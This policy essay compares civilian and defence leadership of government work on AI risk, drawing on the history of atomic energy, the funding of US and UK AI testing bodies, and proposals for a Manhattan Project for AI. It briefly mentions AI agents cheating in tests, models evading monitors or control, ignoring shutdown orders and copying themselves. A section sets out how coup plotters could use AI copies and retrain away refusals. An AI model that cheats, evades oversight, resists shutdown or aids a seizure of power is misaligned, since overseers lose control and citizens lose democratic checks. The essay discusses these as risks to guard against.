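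DARPA staff still judge proposals using a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. He wanted applicants to say what they were trying to do "using absolutely no jargon", how people do it today, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost, and how to check progress midway and at the end. Much writing on existential risk would fail that last test. An advocate could pass it by replacing a date for the end of the world with a prediction that officials can test soon, such as how often next year's models will evade a monitor in a controlled trial. A wrong prediction would still be embarrassing, but the error would be small enough to explain and correct.

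First requests should be small and within the listener's own authority. Caleb W's suggestion of introductory reading for analysts and programme managers is about the smallest. A programme manager could also add one deception test to a purchase already under way, and a war-game designer could include one scenario in which an AI system ignores a shutdown order. Asking for a test gives officials information and leaves the decision with them, whereas Anthropic was defending limits on what the military could do, so officials had to give up some authority to agree.

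Small requests achieve less when they succeed, and a single test won't protect anyone from superintelligence. But officials who turn down a small request have little reason to remember the refusal or defend it. If that makes the chance of a refusal blocking later requests a tenth instead of a half, an advocate facing the odds in the table does better to ask now than to wait, even with no deadline.

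## Should defence or civilian bodies lead?

Advocates with a modest request still have to choose which part of the government to approach. American politicians faced a similar choice in 1945 over who would control atomic energy, and they argued about it for ten months.

### The fight over atomic energy

The War Department moved first, with a bill that two of its lawyers drafted in the summer of 1945. Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it that October. The May–Johnson bill would have set up a part-time commission with a powerful administrator and deputy, both of whom could be military officers. People who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years.

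Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the May–Johnson bill, including Leo Szilard, who had helped draft Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. They feared that an Army administrator would dominate the part-time commissioners, and the secrecy rules alarmed them. They also formed a lobby group, now the Federation of American Scientists, which comments on who should test AI. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time commissioners and no exemption for serving officers. McMahon exaggerated the difference when he presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, because the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control.

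In February 1946, while Congress was debating McMahon's bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress kept the civilian commission but added a military committee to advise it. It also made all information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. When President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August, the scientists got the civilian control they had argued for, but with more secrecy than they wanted.

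The secrecy rules also shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the wartime bomb under agreements that the Senate had never seen. Britain went on to build its own bomb, and Congress did not allow full co-operation again until 1958. A civilian agency with strict enough secrecy rules can therefore alienate allies as badly as an army can.

The new Atomic Energy Commission at first had legal custody of every American bomb. Truman refused to give the weapons to the armed forces in 1948 but began to do so in 1951, during the Korean War. By the early 1960s the military held most of them. The commission went on designing and building weapons, as its successor, the Department of Energy, does today.

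Civilian control did produce serious dissent. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman overruled them three months later. Civilian control hardly slowed the arms race, because the President wanted more bombs and the commission's job was to supply them. The American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

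The commission also had to both promote nuclear energy and keep it safe, and it handled safety badly. In the 1950s it assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in little danger. In 1990 Congress agreed to compensate many of those who had developed cancer. Congress had by then abolished the commission and given safety regulation to a separate body. For safety, separating the promoters from the regulators may matter more than whether either group is military or civilian.

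The comparison with AI is limited because in 1945 the American government owned the laboratories, factories and bombs, so Congress only had to choose who would manage them. Private companies own today's frontier models, and neither civilian nor military agencies have clear legal authority over how those companies train them.

### The American centre

The US government's main civilian body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests of commercial models and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is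 not on the list, although the centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat in tests.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's total funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. It estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to do all the work assigned to it in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million. His bill passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a House budget rule limited the funding in the bill to $20 million.

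The centre also has little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department cut off public access to the model in June, but that the results seem to have made little difference to the decision. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

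Some people hope that closer contact with the White House will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry. A civilian body isn't automatically independent. No law defines the centre's duties, so a president can redirect it more easily than he can redirect an armed service. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also criticises the centre's lack of a legal basis and proper funding.

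### Britain's institute and the American laboratories

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times that of the American centre, while ABC News puts it at about eight times because it leaves out the loan. Unlike the American centre, the institute lists alignment and control among its research subjects, and it studies whether models could copy themselves or evade control. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered, but none that the American centre had.

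The institute has close links with the intelligence services. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, could think of more ways in 2018 for talks with security agencies to do harm than to help. Her job there doesn't prove she has changed her mind, since the institute is a civilian body that draws on intelligence expertise without taking orders from the military.

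The institute cannot force a company to co-operate, and most of the models it needs to see are American. Conner points out that nobody outside the system knows whether the unpublished American testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's spending may buy much less than it has so far.

The US Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories and now has 17, with tens of thousands of staff and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Three of them design or engineer nuclear weapons, so the department, though civilian, does a lot of defence work. The secrecy rule of 1946 gives it a special role in testing AI. A tester can't tell whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb without knowing which answers are right, and few people outside the department are allowed to know. The department's nuclear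 security agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. In 2025 Anthropic and the agency announced a filter that, in early trials, correctly classified 96 per cent of conversations about nuclear topics as harmless or worrying.

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with one of the defence laboratories, say that neither the laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment does enough to avoid being surprised by a rival's AI discoveries.

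All three civilian bodies depend on defence or intelligence agencies for some of their work. The American centre's mandate covers only unclassified tests, so it needs help to find out whether a model could break into a military network. The British institute needs GCHQ's knowledge of how foreign hackers work. The Energy Department has its own intelligence staff but relies on other agencies to intercept foreign communications, which may be the only way to learn what a secret Chinese project has achieved. None of the three could lawfully disable a rogue model's servers in a hostile country, and none has authority over how commanders use AI in war.

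### Who would an obedient AI obey?

Much work on military AI safety aims to make AI systems do what their commanders intend. A system that did this perfectly would not be misaligned in the sense used here, but its commander could still order it to overthrow the government.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems might carry out the same orders promptly. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 members got in and voted to end it within hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited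 soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Davidson and colleagues are most worried about three developments. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A company insider could train a secret loyalty into a model before the government buys it. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

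Plotters could reduce the risk of refusal by replacing people with copies of one AI model. As a rough example, suppose a coup needs 50 people, each with a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If 50 copies of a model with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing do the work, and all make the same decision, the chance is 90 per cent. The true difference would be smaller, because real plots can survive some refusals and soldiers influence one another.

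The same calculation helps to compare two of the proposed safeguards. If armed forces bought AI from several suppliers and used three independent models, each still refusing one time in ten, the plot would go ahead 73 per cent of the time. If they used a single model trained to refuse any part in a coup, whoever gives the order, and it refused nine times in ten, the plot would go ahead only 10 per cent of the time. Reliable refusal therefore reduces the risk more than extra suppliers do, but plotters who could retrain the model might remove its refusals. Davidson and colleagues recommend both measures, as well as independent checks for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable models.

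Others have developed the idea of refusal further. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. In its published principles for its general-purpose Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

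Rich democracies have rarely fallen to coups, which is a reason to doubt that AI-enabled coups are a pressing danger. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. This record is more reassuring about coups that depend on human soldiers than about coups that don't. South Korea was also much richer than Argentina had been in 1975 when Yoon made his attempt.

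The conflict between refusal and control is harder to resolve. A commander would have good reason to distrust a weapon that might refuse an order in battle as unconstitutional, and an enemy could try to trick it into refusing. The Pentagon made a related complaint about Anthropic's contract limits. The law can also be unclear when an order arrives. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, so a model asked to help in the first hour might reasonably have been unsure whether the order was lawful. Designers could reduce the conflict by letting a model decline to act but never resist being switched off, so that a refusal would delay an order without giving the model any power of its own.

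Civilian leadership offers only partial protection, because an American president commands the civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. The danger depends more on how many independent people can block an order. The President's June memorandum on national security forbids companies to disable or alter military AI without the government's approval. This makes it harder for a company executive to turn the military's systems against the state, but it also removes the company as a check on the government.

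### A Manhattan Project for AI

A single government project would concentrate power even further. The congressional commission that proposed one in November 2024 wanted the United States to get AGI first. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of the leading companies' work, because he thought no company could keep a superintelligence safe from Chinese spies.

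A government project could also reduce the number of competitors, which makes disaster less likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. A project with no close rival could stop for safety reasons without being overtaken. That advantage disappears if a foreign project is close behind.

The original Manhattan Project gives less reason to expect a wartime organisation to pay attention to long-term danger. Its director, General Leslie Groves, was reluctant to spend money on anything beyond winning the war. The project's physicists did investigate one existential risk. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others correctly calculated that it could not. But secrecy kept anyone outside the project from checking their work, and the best-known written analysis dates from August 1946, a year after the first test.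 The physicists could also rely on well-understood equations, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for predicting whether people could control a superintelligence.

Secrecy may not secure the lead that a project is supposed to use for safety work. Hatz describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that a secret AI project with the same level of security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Its rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work just before the system was ready. This is a strong objection to plans that postpone safety work until the end, but it has less force against a project that does safety work from the start.

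In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and colleagues were unsure how merging the Western efforts would affect racing or security, and thought the main argument against a merger was that it would concentrate power. When there are several projects, they can expose one another's failures, and a worried engineer can move to another one. An international project would spread control more widely, and Hatz finds some support for reviving the failed 1946 proposal to put an international body in charge of all dangerous work.

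Civilian leadership evidently does not rule out racing. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 under the Energy Department, a civilian body. The government compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, though it is smaller. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, puts the department's funding for it at $293 million, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as an effort to apply AI to science, uniting 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the department's laboratories. The same page announces at the top that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win.

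### Four ways to divide the work

A government could put a defence or intelligence agency in charge of dealing with the risk. It could instead have defence agencies support a civilian lead, limit them to buying AI carefully for their own use, or give them no role.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Foreign reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence leads | Fast if senior leaders care | Strong on spies, hacking and weapons, weak on alignment | Mostly secret, through Congress's defence and intelligence committees | Rivals may see a weapons programme |
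| Defence supports a civilian lead | Slower, because agencies have to agree | The widest range | Civilians can publish results, but agencies may blame one another | Civilian institutes can work together |
| Defence is only a careful buyer | Fast for military purchases | Enough to test what the Pentagon buys | Through contracts and the defence budget | Little reaction |
| No defence role | Slow in an emergency | Lacks secret knowledge | Clearest | Most reassuring, if rivals believe it |

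The June order on frontier models moved the United States towards defence leadership in one area by giving the National Security Agency the deciding role in tests of hacking ability. Officials finished the unpublished framework in about two months. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the President has also put an intelligence chief in charge of his Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. But the Pentagon's Responsible AI team has only three people, which suggests that defence agencies are fast only when their leaders want the work done.

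Keeping defence out altogether would be hard, even though it would be the safest choice if military involvement reliably caused racing. Armed forces will buy powerful AI whatever civilians decide, and someone has to check it. Civilian agencies can also be slow to get the models they need. IFP notes that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, still did not have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. A government that excluded its security agencies would also know less about foreign projects, and might learn only during an emergency that it needed their help.

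Careful buying has few drawbacks and fits with any of the other plans except complete exclusion. The Pentagon could test for deception and require suppliers to report incidents without becoming responsible for AI in general. This would suit people who distrust the military's motives, because it limits what commanders can field and gives them no power over anyone else's research. Careful buying would do little about a dangerous model that the Pentagon does not buy.

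Defence agencies already have some experience of supporting a civilian lead. In November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up a task force, which it chairs, to test AI for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories among the first members, which contribute experts and equipment and help to develop tests. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed tests in classified settings.

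The specialists could evidently work together under a civilian chair. The arrangement worked less well when senior officials had to make a decision, as they did about the Anthropic models a month after those agreements. In June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre and the National Security Agency work together, which suggests he didn't expect them to do so otherwise.

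Foreign governments would probably find a civilian lead easiest to deal with. The American centre and the British institute have agreed to share research and tests. Chinese universities and research institutes launched a counterpart in early 2025, so American civilians have a non-military body to talk to in China. Some things remain hard to share whoever leads. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety co-operation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. A civilian agency that depends on classified tests could face the same problem.

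A civilian lead with defence support looks like the best of the four options, but only if the civilian body is much stronger than the American centre is now. Congress would have to define the centre's duties in law and protect its director from being dismissed after only four days. The centre would also need access to classified test results and the right to publish what it safely can. Defence agencies could help at once, because existing law, as IFP points out, lets other agencies pay the centre for evaluations or lend it staff, though IFP considers these stopgaps. Even the full $84 million is less than the Pentagon spends in an hour. But the centre would have to avoid depending on the Pentagon's money, since it might then hesitate to criticise a system the Pentagon wanted.

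Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer's sources mention the Energy Department, the State Department and the Pentagon as possible homes. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise, and can handle secrets without putting the centre under military command. But it also runs the Genesis Mission, so it would be promoting AI while judging its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.
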